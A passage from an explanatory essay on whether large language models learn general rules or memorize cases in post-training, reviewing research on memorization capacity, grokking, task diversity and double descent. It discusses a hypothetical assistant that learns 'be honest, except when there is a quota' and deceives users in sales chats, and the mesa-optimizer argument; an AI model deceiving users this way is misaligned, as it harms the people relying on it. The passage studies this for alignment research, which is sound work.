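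Morris and colleagues mention an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. It can store about 29 billion bits, while its training text contains about 30 trillion bits, roughly a thousand times as much.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes this model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. That is three million tokens, or six million bits, which is 0.02% of the model's capacity. Filling the model would take about 29 million such examples. The table of 10,000 test situations, at a million bits, would take up 0.0035%.

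According to Thinking Machines Lab, leading models now have more than a trillion parameters and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, while post-training involves a gigabit or a megabit of data. A model with one trillion parameters would have a capacity of 3.6 trillion bits, and 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text would be 17 times that size. A gigabit of post-training data would fill 0.03% of the capacity, nearly the same percentage as for the earlier model, which is 125 times smaller and has a much smaller post-training set.

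How far the pretraining text exceeds what a model can store depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 to 20 for models trained to get the best result from a given budget, and up to 60,000 for small models trained for a very long time so that they are cheap to run.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Pretraining text compared with capacity |
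|---|---|---|
| Best use of a training budget, low end | 7 | 4 times |
| Best use of a training budget, high end | 20 | 11 times |
| One trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 30 | 17 times |
| Eight billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 1,000 times |
| Small model, very long training | 60,000 | 33,000 times |

The conclusion is fragile at the low end, because at one bit per token instead of two, the text would be only twice as large as the capacity. Capacity is much scarcer in a small, heavily trained model than in a very large one.

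Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a reward for a good result, supplies even less information than example replies do. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual methods yield roughly one bit per attempt, because the reward shows only whether the attempt went well. In one of its experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which yields about 320,000 bits. Training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 5.3 million attempts, which at one bit each would fill less than two millionths of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. The one-bit figure covers only what the reward reveals about the task, and a model can still memorize answers it produced itself.

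Premise 2 of the argument, that the situations would not fit in the model, is true of pretraining text but false of the examples developers use to shape conduct. Those examples would fit thousands of times over, even if the model stored them word for word. Limited capacity is therefore a reason to think a model learns a general understanding of what deception is, but not a reason to think it learns a general policy of honesty. If a trillion-parameter model devoted 1% of its capacity to conduct, it would have room for 36 million separate rules of 1,000 bits each.

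A model also inherits personas from pretraining, when storage capacity was scarce. But selecting one of them takes few bits, even when the choice depends on the context.

### Storage that pretraining has already used

A natural objection is that if pretraining offers the network a thousand times more information than it can hold, the network should be full when post-training begins, and new behavior would have to compete for space with what it already stores.

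Marek and colleagues tested this in small models. They pretrained one with six million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish text. To protect its English, they had the model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalized changes in its predictions on that text during fine-tuning. The model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English. In their other experiments, larger models and models with less pretraining also forgot less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports the same dependence on size, with small models losing up to 80% of their pretraining progress.

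The objection is therefore right about small, heavily trained models. If results from networks as small as Marek's carry over to the largest models, the objection is weaker for those, because at around 30 tokens per parameter they are closer to Marek's second model than to the first.

Even a full network can learn new behavior by overwriting something else. When Marek and colleagues protected the old knowledge only weakly, all their models, including the saturated ones, learned the new data as well as required, but with severe forgetting. Tan and colleagues found that a pretrained model stored as many bits of random strings per parameter as Morris and colleagues had found in models trained from scratch, though it may have lost some earlier knowledge. To store six million bits, a full eight-billion-parameter model would have to overwrite about 0.02% of its storage.

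Forgetting also doesn't always mean that a model has run out of space. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models that learned facts about one set of people and then trained on another. Recall of the old facts collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people, so the new facts cannot have crowded out the old ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a pretrained model that learned new facts about made-up individuals recovered the old facts with further training and kept the new ones, so a lack of space cannot have caused the forgetting. When the new facts were about real people or products, the model never recovered the old ones.

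### Conduct is easier to store than random strings

Random strings have no pattern, but examples of honest replies have a great deal in common, so a network could store the replies in far fewer bits than the sum above allows. That would leave even more spare capacity. Finding the pattern would save space, but a network may not find it.

Basareh and colleagues tested two kinds of patterned facts. In one, every relation ran both ways, so that if A was a sibling of B, then B was a sibling of A. In the other, some facts followed from two others, as when the mother of someone's parent is their grandmother. With 360 or more facts, memorizing the patterned facts took a smaller network than memorizing the same number of random ones. But this advantage appeared only after a thorough search for the best training settings, including the penalty on large weights. When the researchers tuned only the size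 of the training steps and the number of examples per step, networks had to be as large for the patterned facts as for the random ones.

The length of a training set is also a poor measure of how much it teaches. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting only the information that helps with new cases. They add up the bits a model needs to encode each training answer before training on it, then subtract the bits the trained model would need for the same number of new answers. Suppose a model needs 50,000 bits for 1,000 answers during training, and 40 bits for each new answer afterwards. The difference is 50,000 − 40,000, or 10,000 bits. For random labels the difference is close to zero, because learning some of them doesn't help predict the next one. The random-string test, by contrast, counts only information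 that helps with the stored cases.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to fine-tuning. When a model already had a capability from pretraining, a few bits, sometimes from a single example, were often enough to bring out a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new capability took orders of magnitude more bits. A pretrained model can write both honest and deceptive replies, so fine-tuning may need only a few bits to bring out either.

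A given behavior probably doesn't take a fixed amount of storage. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed trained adapters to find the smallest file that still kept 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. More varied training examples led to larger files. But the same three datasets needed quite different amounts of storage across seven base models, and the dataset that needed the most on one model did not always need the most on another.

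### What training does with spare room

Capacity sets an upper limit on what a network can memorize, but a network may use very little of it. Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter with 2.2 million parameters memorized while learning three-digit addition. At two bits per parameter, it could have held over four million bits. The base model already got 77% of the sums right, and training the adapter on 2,000 examples raised this to about 95%.

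The researchers compared how well the adapter predicted the answers to its 2,000 training sums and to 2,000 others, correcting for any difference in difficulty. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, the adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its training sums, or about a tenth of a bit per sum. After reinforcement learning, it had stored about 57 bits. The model already mostly knew the rule for doing the sums, and nearly all of the adapter's capacity went unused.

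They also planted secrets that no rule could predict, such as a random code belonging to one user, in the training data for a different task. Supervised fine-tuning stored most of this information. The adapter kept 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number when the number appeared once in the training set, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets, because the model hardly ever guessed the right code and so received almost no reward.

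This gives some support to the view that consistent behavior reflects a rule, since a model with ample capacity memorized little when it had a rule to use. But addition is an easy case, because the rule covers every sum and no training example contradicted it. Post-training data can contain honest replies everywhere except in a few hundred sales chats, and those chats may be more like the planted codes than like the sums. Tan and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters, and larger models may need fewer repetitions to memorize such cases. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, larger networks needed fewer presentations to memorize a string. Practice at memorizing also helped. When the researchers replaced all the strings halfway through training, the networks learned the new set much faster than the first, and the largest single-layer network memorized some of the new 100-bit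 strings after seeing them once.

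## What happens in experiments that vary only the size of the network

If networks learn rules because they are short of storage, then a network too small to store its training examples should learn the rule behind them, and a much larger network should store the examples. Researchers can test this by training networks of several sizes on the same data and then testing each one on cases left out of training. Most of these experiments use arithmetic or made-up grammars, where the rule is known and researchers can easily check whether a network follows it.

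The results suggest that larger networks memorize more readily, but that whether a network learns a general rule also depends on how varied its training data is and how long training lasts.

### A small network that adds and large ones that recite

The most direct evidence for the prediction comes from *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025). The researchers trained transformers of four sizes on single-digit additions and subtractions, such as 3 + 4 and 3 − 4. They held back four of the 200 possible problems, the ones that combine 5 and 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5). They then tested each network ten times on each of these four, because a language model's output is partly random. In a separate experiment, they trained the same four designs, with slightly more parameters, on 50 sentences that each name a capital city, a task with no rule to find.

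| Parameters (arithmetic) | Additions and subtractions right | Held-out attempts right | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100% | 40 of 40 | 8% |
| 5,260 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The three larger networks solved every problem they had seen in training but failed on the ones they hadn't. Barron and White conclude that the smallest network was too small to memorize the problems and so had to learn their structure, while the others had enough capacity to memorize them and did. The 5,260-parameter network got a couple of the held-out additions right early in training, but got them wrong after about 5,000 steps.

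The score of forty out of forty is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from only four problems, two of which have the same answer. The researchers also scored each network at its best point in training, which they chose using a test that included the held-out problems. The smallest network reached 100% several times during training but did not hold that score consistently.

The largest network also had six layers instead of one, a learning rate a thousand times lower, and two kinds of regularization, meaning training methods that discourage overfitting. Barron and White got the same pattern when they repeated the experiments with the same regularization for every network, but the learning rates still differed. These differences don't affect the main result, because the switch happens between the networks with 1,460 and 5,260 parameters, which had the same settings.

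A more serious problem is that the smallest network had learned very little. When Barron and White tested it on problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got none of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. This was a hard test for a network trained only on single-digit inputs, but a network that had learned to add would have gotten some of the additions right. Barron and White call the result narrow extrapolation, not generalization. The network had a rule that worked on missing problems inside the 0-to-9 grid but not on problems outside it.

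Their last experiment counts against the claim that limited capacity produces rules. They trained each network on the arithmetic and the capitals together. The second-smallest network now had too little capacity for both. It recalled only 88% of the capitals and got 95% of the additions and 97% of the subtractions right. If limited capacity were enough to produce a rule, this network should have learned one, since a rule for the arithmetic would have freed capacity for the capitals. It still got none of the held-out problems right. The smallest network fell below 40% on the arithmetic and could no longer solve the held-out problems.

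### Memorizing and generalizing at different speeds

A network large enough to memorize its training examples may still learn a general rule, if it learns the rule first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye measured how long a network takes to memorize and how long it takes to learn the rule. They wanted to predict the network size at which grokking begins. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only later gets new ones right.

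The task was modular division, the counterpart of ordinary division in clock arithmetic. If *p* is a prime number, then *a* divided by *b* is the whole number *c* from 0 to *p* − 1 for which *b* × *c* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. When *p* is 7, dividing 3 by 2 gives 5, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. Song and Ye trained small two-layer transformers on half of the *p*(*p* − 1) possible problems and tested them on the rest.

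To find out how much storage a table would need, they used the random-data method of Morris and colleagues and got a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. The number of bits in a table of training answers is

*K* = *α* *p*(*p* − 1) log₂(*p* + 2)

where *α* is the share of problems used for training. The logarithm is the number of bits it takes to pick out one of the *p* + 2 symbols in the network's vocabulary, which are the *p* numbers, a division sign and an equals sign. For *p* = 113 and *α* = ½ there are 6,328 training problems at 6.85 bits each, or about 43,300 bits. Dividing by 0.785 gives about 55,000 parameters.

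Capacity only partly predicts whether a network memorizes before it learns the rule. The results fit fairly well with the idea that networks below 55,000 parameters must find the rule or fail. The smallest networks to get nearly every problem right, both old and new, had slightly fewer parameters than a table of the answers would require, so they must have found something shorter. But many networks well above 55,000 parameters learned the rule without any sign of memorizing first.

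Song and Ye explain this by comparing two times, which they measure in epochs, or passes through the training data. The memorizing time, T_mem, is how long a network takes to memorize random answers to as many problems as the division task has. The generalizing time, T_gen, is how long it takes to get 99% of the unseen division problems right. They measured both for primes from 97 to 139, with ten runs for each combination of prime and network size, and fitted two formulas:

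T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5*f*), where *f* = *K* / (0.785 *P*)

T_gen = 8.02 × 10^8 × *p*^(−0.452) × *P*^(−1.11)

*P* is the number of parameters, and *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the table would fill. For random answers, the memorizing time depended almost entirely on this share, regardless of network or dataset size. A nearly full network memorizes very slowly, and memorizing time falls steeply as spare capacity grows. Larger networks also generalize faster, but only roughly in proportion to their size. For *p* = 113, the formulas give the following.

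| Parameters | Share of capacity the table fills | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55% | 15,000 | 270 |
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 23% | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 11% | 16 | 45 |

A network with 100,000 parameters has almost twice the capacity it needs to memorize the table. But memorizing it would take more than 50 times as long as learning the rule, so the network learns the rule. At 500,000 parameters memorizing is faster, though this row is outside the range of shares that Song and Ye used to fit the formulas.

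Three regimes appear as networks grow. The smallest networks solve neither the training problems nor new ones. Networks of intermediate size generalize at once, because generalizing is faster than memorizing. The largest memorize the training problems first and generalize later, a pattern called grokking. A penalty on large weights during training helps explain why these networks eventually adopt the general rule.

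The measured crossing point of the two times ranked the ten primes almost perfectly by the network size at which grokking began, but grokking typically began about 32% below it. At *p* = 113, all ten runs with about 138,000 parameters fitted the training problems before they could solve the new ones. In the quickest run, however, the lag was only two epochs, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary gap between practiced and unpracticed problems. Changes to the training settings shifted the relationship, and the experiments on network depth produced too few usable cases to draw a conclusion.

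### Why more data can prevent memorization at any size

The same formulas predict that memorizing becomes slower relative to generalizing as the prime *p* grows. A larger prime means more training problems, so the table to memorize gets longer, while the extra examples let a network of a given size find the rule somewhat sooner. The formulas predict that the two times stop crossing at a *p* of about 168, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 193. Above that, generalizing would be faster at every size, so no network would consistently memorize first.

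Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. They found five exceptions beyond the predicted limit, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. Many runs at 197 also showed short delays, and one other network size had a delay in eight of ten runs.

When Song and Ye measured the two times again directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the curves still crossed at all six, contrary to the prediction, though usually at much larger network sizes. The formulas correctly predicted that consistent grokking would become rarer as the primes grew, but the hard limit at 168 comes from extrapolating them beyond the data they were based on.

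When the researchers trained on a smaller share of the problems at *p* = 197, consistent grokking returned. It began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the problems, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. Here the amount of data changed a network's behavior, while the rule and the network's design stayed the same.

The speed account also offers another explanation for Barron and White's result. Each of their problems has 19 possible answers, so storing one answer takes at most 4.25 bits, and a table of all 196 training answers needs at most about 830 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, their smallest network could hold about 1,150 bits, enough for the table. But the table would have filled about 70% of that network, compared with 20% of the next one and 5% of the one after. The designs differ, so these percentages are rough. They suggest that the smallest network may have found its narrow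 rule because memorizing was slow rather than impossible.

The speed account does not explain why Barron and White's largest network never found the rule. After 1.5 million training steps, it still got none of the held-out problems right. Song and Ye's networks had thousands of training examples, compared with 196 for Barron and White's, and a much heavier penalty on large weights. Either difference might matter.

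### Varying the number of tasks as well as the size

In these experiments, a network has one rule to learn. An assistant handles many kinds of situation, and a network could memorize those kinds instead of the individual cases. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by controlling how many tasks a network was trained on.

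Each task has eight secret numbers. The answer is the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by its secret number, plus a little random noise. The network sees up to 16 worked examples from one task and has to predict the next answer. It must work out the secret numbers from these examples without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The researchers drew a fixed pool of tasks, and every training sequence came from one task in the pool.

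The network has two good strategies. It can memorize the pool and use the examples to decide which known task it is facing, or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the secret numbers directly, whatever they are. No method beats memorization on tasks from the pool, so training always rewards it. Memorization does badly on a new task because the right numbers aren't in the pool.

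An eight-layer transformer trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if it had memorized them. As the number of tasks grew, its behavior moved toward ridge regression, the general method. Up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks moved the network closer to memorizing. Beyond that threshold, more training moved it closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have scored better in training.

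A smaller network, with four layers and half the width, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The larger network thus needed about eight times as many different tasks before it settled on the general method. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, as the capacity argument predicts. Making the large one wider had no effect. Raventós and colleagues suspect that capacity matters only up to a point, and that the larger network had passed it.

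The researchers also tested whether the network was only memorizing tasks imprecisely. They built a version of the memorizing strategy that stores each task approximately, and tuned the amount of imprecision to do as well as possible on new tasks. The network still did better, so it had learned something beyond an imprecise copy of the pool.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of which of the two strategies a network will use, and tests it on the regression task, a classification task and an urn task. In the urn task, a network sees a series of colored balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next. It can memorize the mix of colors in every training urn and infer which urn the balls come from, or it can just count how many balls of each color it has seen.

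In all three tasks, more different urns or tasks moved networks toward the general strategy. Longer training could do the opposite. With a pool of middling size, a network often learned the general strategy first and then gave it up for the memorizing one. The theory describes this with a formula for the log odds, which are positive when memorizing dominates the network's behavior and negative when the general strategy does:

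log odds = *γ* *N*^(1−*a*) Δ*L* − (*K*_M^*β* − *K*_G^*β*) log 2

*N* is the amount of training. Δ*L* is how much better memorizing predicts the training data than the general strategy does. *K*_M and *K*_G are the lengths in bits of the memorizing and general strategies. The researchers estimated these lengths by compressing a program for each strategy along with the data it needs. The constants *γ*, *a* and *β* come from fitting the formula to a network's behavior.

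The first term is the evidence for memorizing, which grows with training. The second is the penalty for a longer strategy. Early in training there is little evidence, so the penalty favors the shorter, general strategy. If training continues, the evidence can outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to memorizing. A larger pool makes the memorizing strategy longer, which delays the switch, and the delay grew faster than the pool did. If the pool is so varied that both strategies predict nearly the same answers, Δ*L* is close to zero and the switch may not happen in any practical amount of training.

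Network size enters the formula through *β*. When the researchers widened the feed-forward layers, *β* fell exponentially and the networks memorized more. Suppose the memorizing strategy takes 10,000 bits and the general one takes 1,000. The difference in brackets, which is the penalty for the memorizing strategy's extra length, is about 68 when *β* = 0.5 and about 8 when *β* = 0.3.

The theory fits the networks' behavior very closely, with only three fitted constants for each setting. But it covers only small transformers with two strategies to choose between, and its measure of length may not match how complex a strategy is for a real network. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even with a very diverse pool. Raventós and colleagues saw the opposite in regression with large pools, and the threshold did not move when they trained their small network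 four times as long. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, variety in the training data delays memorizing but may not prevent it.

### Rules that networks learn and then lose

The pattern of learning a rule first and memorizing examples later also appears in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step and are best known for producing images. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained them on 20,000 different strings from an artificial grammar that allows about 6.4 billion. If a model produces a valid string outside this set, it has learned something about the grammar, but if it reproduces a training string, it has probably memorized that string.

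Models of every width first learned to produce new valid strings and then began to copy. The time between the two was shorter in wider models. The widest model (width 4,096, 409 million parameters) was producing more than 95% copies within 4,000 epochs, while a model of width 256 had barely reached 10% after 100,000 epochs.

Limited storage can't explain why the widest model learned the grammar. Identifying one of 6.4 billion strings takes about 33 bits, so the whole training set contains at most about 650,000 bits. The model had hundreds of parameters per bit, yet it still went through a period of producing new valid strings. The narrow model also memorized some of its training data. It rarely copied a whole string, but it reproduced large pieces of training strings, especially common pieces, more often than the grammar would explain.

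The researchers found a similar difference when they trained two image models on 10,000 photographs of faces. The model with 63 million parameters began to memorize later than the one with 109 million, and memorized more slowly. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that, in image experiments, a larger diffusion model needed a larger training set to switch from memorizing to producing new images.

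*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* reports the same order in small language models that learned an artificial grammar. The researchers trained models of three sizes for a million steps. At first, all three predicted new sequences as well as ones from their training data, and approached the best score possible from knowing the grammar alone. The smallest model stayed at that level. The middle one later got better at the training sequences and somewhat worse at new ones, and the largest changed in the same ways, but much more.

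This seems to contradict Morris and colleagues, who found that models memorize until they reach capacity and then generalize. The two findings may be compatible, because the experiments varied different things. Morris and colleagues increased the amount of data and looked at the result of training, whereas the grammar experiment followed models through very long training on a small dataset.

Pretrained language models provide some evidence too. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger versions generally did better on test problems. They also predicted the test data better early in fine-tuning, but their predictions got worse faster when fine-tuning went on too long. A bigger model can therefore generalize better if fine-tuning stops at a sensible point, but memorize more if it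 continues.

A network can also be too small to find a rule. In *Reason to Rote*, a transformer with four layers and a width of 256 learned an addition task and memorized the wrong answers that the researchers had mixed in. On a two-step reasoning task, a transformer of the same size did not reach perfect accuracy on new cases, but a larger one did. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) tested whether language models could extend what they had learned about people's beliefs to more complicated cases, such as beliefs about other people's beliefs. Accuracy on the new cases rose as models grew from 370 million parameters to over a billion, then leveled off. It changed little when the researchers shrank the model to 80 million. Over this range, more capacity did not worsen generalization.

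### Which version of the capacity claim survives

The experiments indicate that, with the data and training procedure held fixed, a larger network usually memorizes sooner, which shortens the period when it has learned the rule but memorized little. Whether it keeps the rule, or finds it again later, depends on the rest of the training setup. Size alone doesn't determine whether a network learns a rule. The large networks in the diffusion and grammar experiments learned rules early, and some small networks were too small to learn the rule at all.

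Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a network will memorize or generalize, because the same network can be large for one dataset and small for another. The share of its capacity that the data would fill, together with the variety of the data, is a better guide. Pretraining text exceeds a model's capacity, while a gigabit of post-training data would fill only about 0.03% of a trillion-parameter model.

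On Song and Ye's curve, a share of 0.03% is far into the region where memorizing is fast. Their formula would put the memorizing time at about three epochs, the lowest value it allows. That figure is not reliable for a model millions of times larger than theirs, trained differently on a different kind of data. But the direction is still worth taking seriously, because the pressure from limited capacity weakens when networks grow and the data that shapes their conduct does not grow with them.

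More varied data has the opposite effect to a larger network, so making a model ten times larger while also training it on many more kinds of situations may leave the balance between general rules and memorized cases about the same. Today's largest models have both enormous capacity and enormously varied pretraining data, and none of these experiments can show how the two together affect behavior.

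### How far the toy tasks carry over to conduct

Most of these experiments use networks with no pretraining. These networks have to discover a rule before they can generalize, and they may memorize the training examples first. An assistant already has a grasp of honesty from pretraining, so it may learn the rule "do not deceive the user" very quickly, and could do so instead of memorizing cases even where memorizing is also fast. This is a reason to expect more general conduct from an assistant than the toy results suggest, and it fits the addition experiment by Tan and colleagues.

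But pretraining makes other rules easy to learn too. A model that understands honesty also understands salesmanship and flattery, and "be honest, except when there is a quota" uses ideas it already has. The toy experiments usually compare a correct rule with a list of cases, but the developer in the heater example is worried about a choice between two rules that fit the same training data. The times that Song and Ye measured have no bearing on which of those two the model would learn first.

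Toy networks are also trained on each example far more often than fine-tuned models are. Barron and White trained for 30,000 steps, and each step covered at least half of their dataset, so each problem came up about 15,000 times or more. Developers typically make only a few passes over fine-tuning data. Much of the memorization in these experiments sets in late, after a period of good generalization, and ordinary fine-tuning may end before then. Larger models need fewer passes, however. The largest one-layer networks of Nguyen and colleagues memorized a string after as few as two presentations.

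The results on task variety are the most useful to apply to an assistant's conduct, because they concern what data a developer should collect. Suppose that the 10,000 situations in the assistant's record are variations on 50 basic kinds. For Raventós and colleagues' networks, the number of tasks mattered, not the number of examples. Below the threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the networks more specialized. If conduct works in a similar way, another 10,000 customer-support chats would do little to improve the assistant's honesty in a sales chat, while a few hundred new kinds of situation might improve it a great deal. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide language into tasks and count them. This is harder for conduct, because a developer might count a sales chat with a quota as another customer conversation, while the network might treat it as something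 else.

The limits of a rule are also harder to find in an assistant's behavior than in arithmetic. Barron and White's smallest network looked as if it could add until someone tried a number above 9. The numbers above 9 are known in advance, but nobody has a comparable list of the situations in which an assistant could lie, so a developer may not know which untested cases fall just outside those the assistant handles well.

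## Why large networks can still prefer simple solutions

Post-training data takes up so little of a large model's capacity that limited capacity cannot be what makes the model learn a rule from it. The main reply to this worry is that training also favors simple solutions for other reasons, some of which persist or even get stronger as networks grow. The first evidence for this is that some networks with plenty of room to memorize learned something general anyway.

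### Networks that can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, after replacing every label with a random one. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, with the same training settings used for the true labels. They misclassified 90% of new images, the error rate expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels, networks of this kind recognize most new images correctly, even though they could memorize the labels instead.

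As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, classical learning theory guarantees that a model will do about as well on new cases as on its training set if the class of models it comes from is not too flexible. Roughly, a class is flexible if it can fit any labels it is given. Networks that can fit random labels are too flexible for the guarantee to be informative, yet they still generalize.

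The networks could fit the random labels only by memorizing them. With the true labels, they had just as much capacity to memorize, but they learned something that worked on new images.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that the same thing happens with much simpler models. Its example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x* with a coefficient on each. With 150 powers available, the polynomial can fit almost any set of points, including pure noise. The example then adds a penalty that grows with each power. If the penalty doubles each time, a coefficient of 1 has a penalty of 2 on *x* and 1,024 on *x*^10. When the data points lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line, and the polynomial uses the higher powers only when fitting the data requires them.

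Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others. Allowing only straight lines would be a hard restriction. The argument from limited capacity relies on a hard restriction, which loosens as networks grow. A soft preference can remain even when a network is large enough to represent all the solutions. Wilson wrote the polynomial's penalty by hand, but for a neural network, researchers have to find out where the preference comes from and what it favors.

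### Double descent

One clue is how errors change as a network grows. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described the pattern, called double descent, in 2018, according to Hubinger's post *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues then showed it in several kinds of modern network in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). In one experiment, they trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the training data, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong.

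The smallest networks cannot fit the training set. Larger ones learn more of the real structure and make fewer errors on new images. As size increases further, these errors rise and peak around the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit the whole training set. Beyond this threshold the errors fall again, although every network there already fits the training data almost perfectly.

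A small example helps explain the peak. Suppose the right answer is always the sum of two inputs, so the correct weights are 1 and 1. A model is trained on two examples. The first has inputs 1 and 1 and the answer 2. The second has inputs 1 and 1.1 and the answer 2.2, instead of the correct 2.1. The only weights that fit both answers are 0 and 2. Because of an error of 0.1 in one training answer, the model outputs 0 instead of 3 for the inputs 3 and 0.

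If the model also receives a third input that is unrelated to the answer but happens to be 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, infinitely many sets of three weights fit both examples. Ordinary training that starts with all weights at zero converges to the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.995, 1.005 and 0.0995. The first two weights are nearly right, and the third accounts for most of the mistake. For the inputs 3 and 0, the model answers 2.99 if the third input is 0 and 3.08 if it is 1.

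Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deep networks. At the threshold, effectively only one solution fits the training data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins it. Past the threshold, many solutions fit, and training finds one that stores the wrong labels without much damage elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short account of the same experiments, nobody yet understood why training finds solutions like this.

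Increasing a network's size is only one way to move it across the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. Longer training raises this number, so a large network can improve, get worse and improve again over a single run. More data can push a network back toward the threshold, and in one translation experiment, some transformers did worse with 4.5 times as many training sentences.

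### Whether larger models are simpler

In *Inductive biases stick around*, an AI Alignment Forum post about AI safety, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) compares two networks of different sizes that both fit the same dataset perfectly. If the larger one does better on new cases, the advantage must come from what training favors among the solutions that fit, since both networks fit the training data equally well. If training roughly favors simple solutions, the larger network has found a simpler one.

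Simplicity should keep mattering as models become more powerful. With a fixed number of examples, a larger network has more solutions that fit them, so the biases of training should have more influence on which one it learns. This bears on the argument that training may produce mesa-optimizers because they are short, compressed policies. That argument would be weaker if large models did not favor compression.

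Hubinger limited the claim to networks with zero training error. He accepted that a larger network has more parameters and that the shortest full description of its weights would probably be longer too, because much of each weight is noise. He guessed that its "essential complexity" would be lower if one could leave out the noise.

In one of three objections from the forum's readers, samsamoa pointed out that double descent appears only when training goes on far longer than necessary. Developers usually stop when performance on a separate set of examples stops improving, and then larger models do better, with no peak in errors. OpenAI likewise reports the effect when models are trained without early stopping or other safeguards against overfitting. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found that image classifiers showed no second descent over the course of training when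 fewer than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. With 10% wrong labels, wide networks had a strong second descent, but their errors were lowest before the peak, so stopping early worked better than training to the end.

Hubinger replied that bigger models would still have better inductive biases, even if stopping training early smoothed out the curve. Samsamoa was willing to accept that, and objected only to a sudden switch from one regime to another. But a larger network's better performance is evidence of a simpler solution only if both networks fit the training data equally well. If both stop training earlier, the larger one may do better partly because it has learned more of the data.

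Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected that "simple" can mean either smooth, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, or short to describe. A tall square wave, which jumps between two values at regular intervals, is short to describe but not smooth, while a random walk is smooth but takes a long description. Penalizing large weights only makes a model smoother, and storing each weight with fewer digits only shortens its description.

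In the worked example, the model with three weights has a sum of squares of about 2 and the model with two has a sum of 4, so the larger model is simpler by that measure. But the smaller model's weights, "0 and 2", are much shorter to write than "0.995, 1.005 and 0.0995". Hubinger's argument about mesa-optimizers concerns short descriptions. If double descent comes from a preference for small weights, it supports that argument only to the extent that models with small weights also have short descriptions. Maxwell wasn't aware of any argument that they should.

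Whether a network favors smooth policies or short ones also affects its behavior. A network that favors smooth policies would tend to treat a sales chat like the most similar conversations it has seen, while one that favors short policies could just as well adopt a brief rule that makes its behavior change abruptly.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that double descent was real but doubted that it occurred in most realistic settings. He also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, with far too little capacity to fit all their training data. If so, what happens past the interpolation threshold hardly matters. He thought the case for mesa-optimizers didn't depend on double descent, since the human brain is underparameterized too.

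Shah's expectation has held for pretraining text, but not for the much smaller datasets that shape conduct. A large model is far beyond the threshold for a dataset of that size, even if developers stop training before the model fits it perfectly. Shah said in the same discussion that inductive biases should matter more when the model grows and the data stay the same. The result of post-training therefore depends heavily on what those biases favor.

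### Why memorizing gets more expensive

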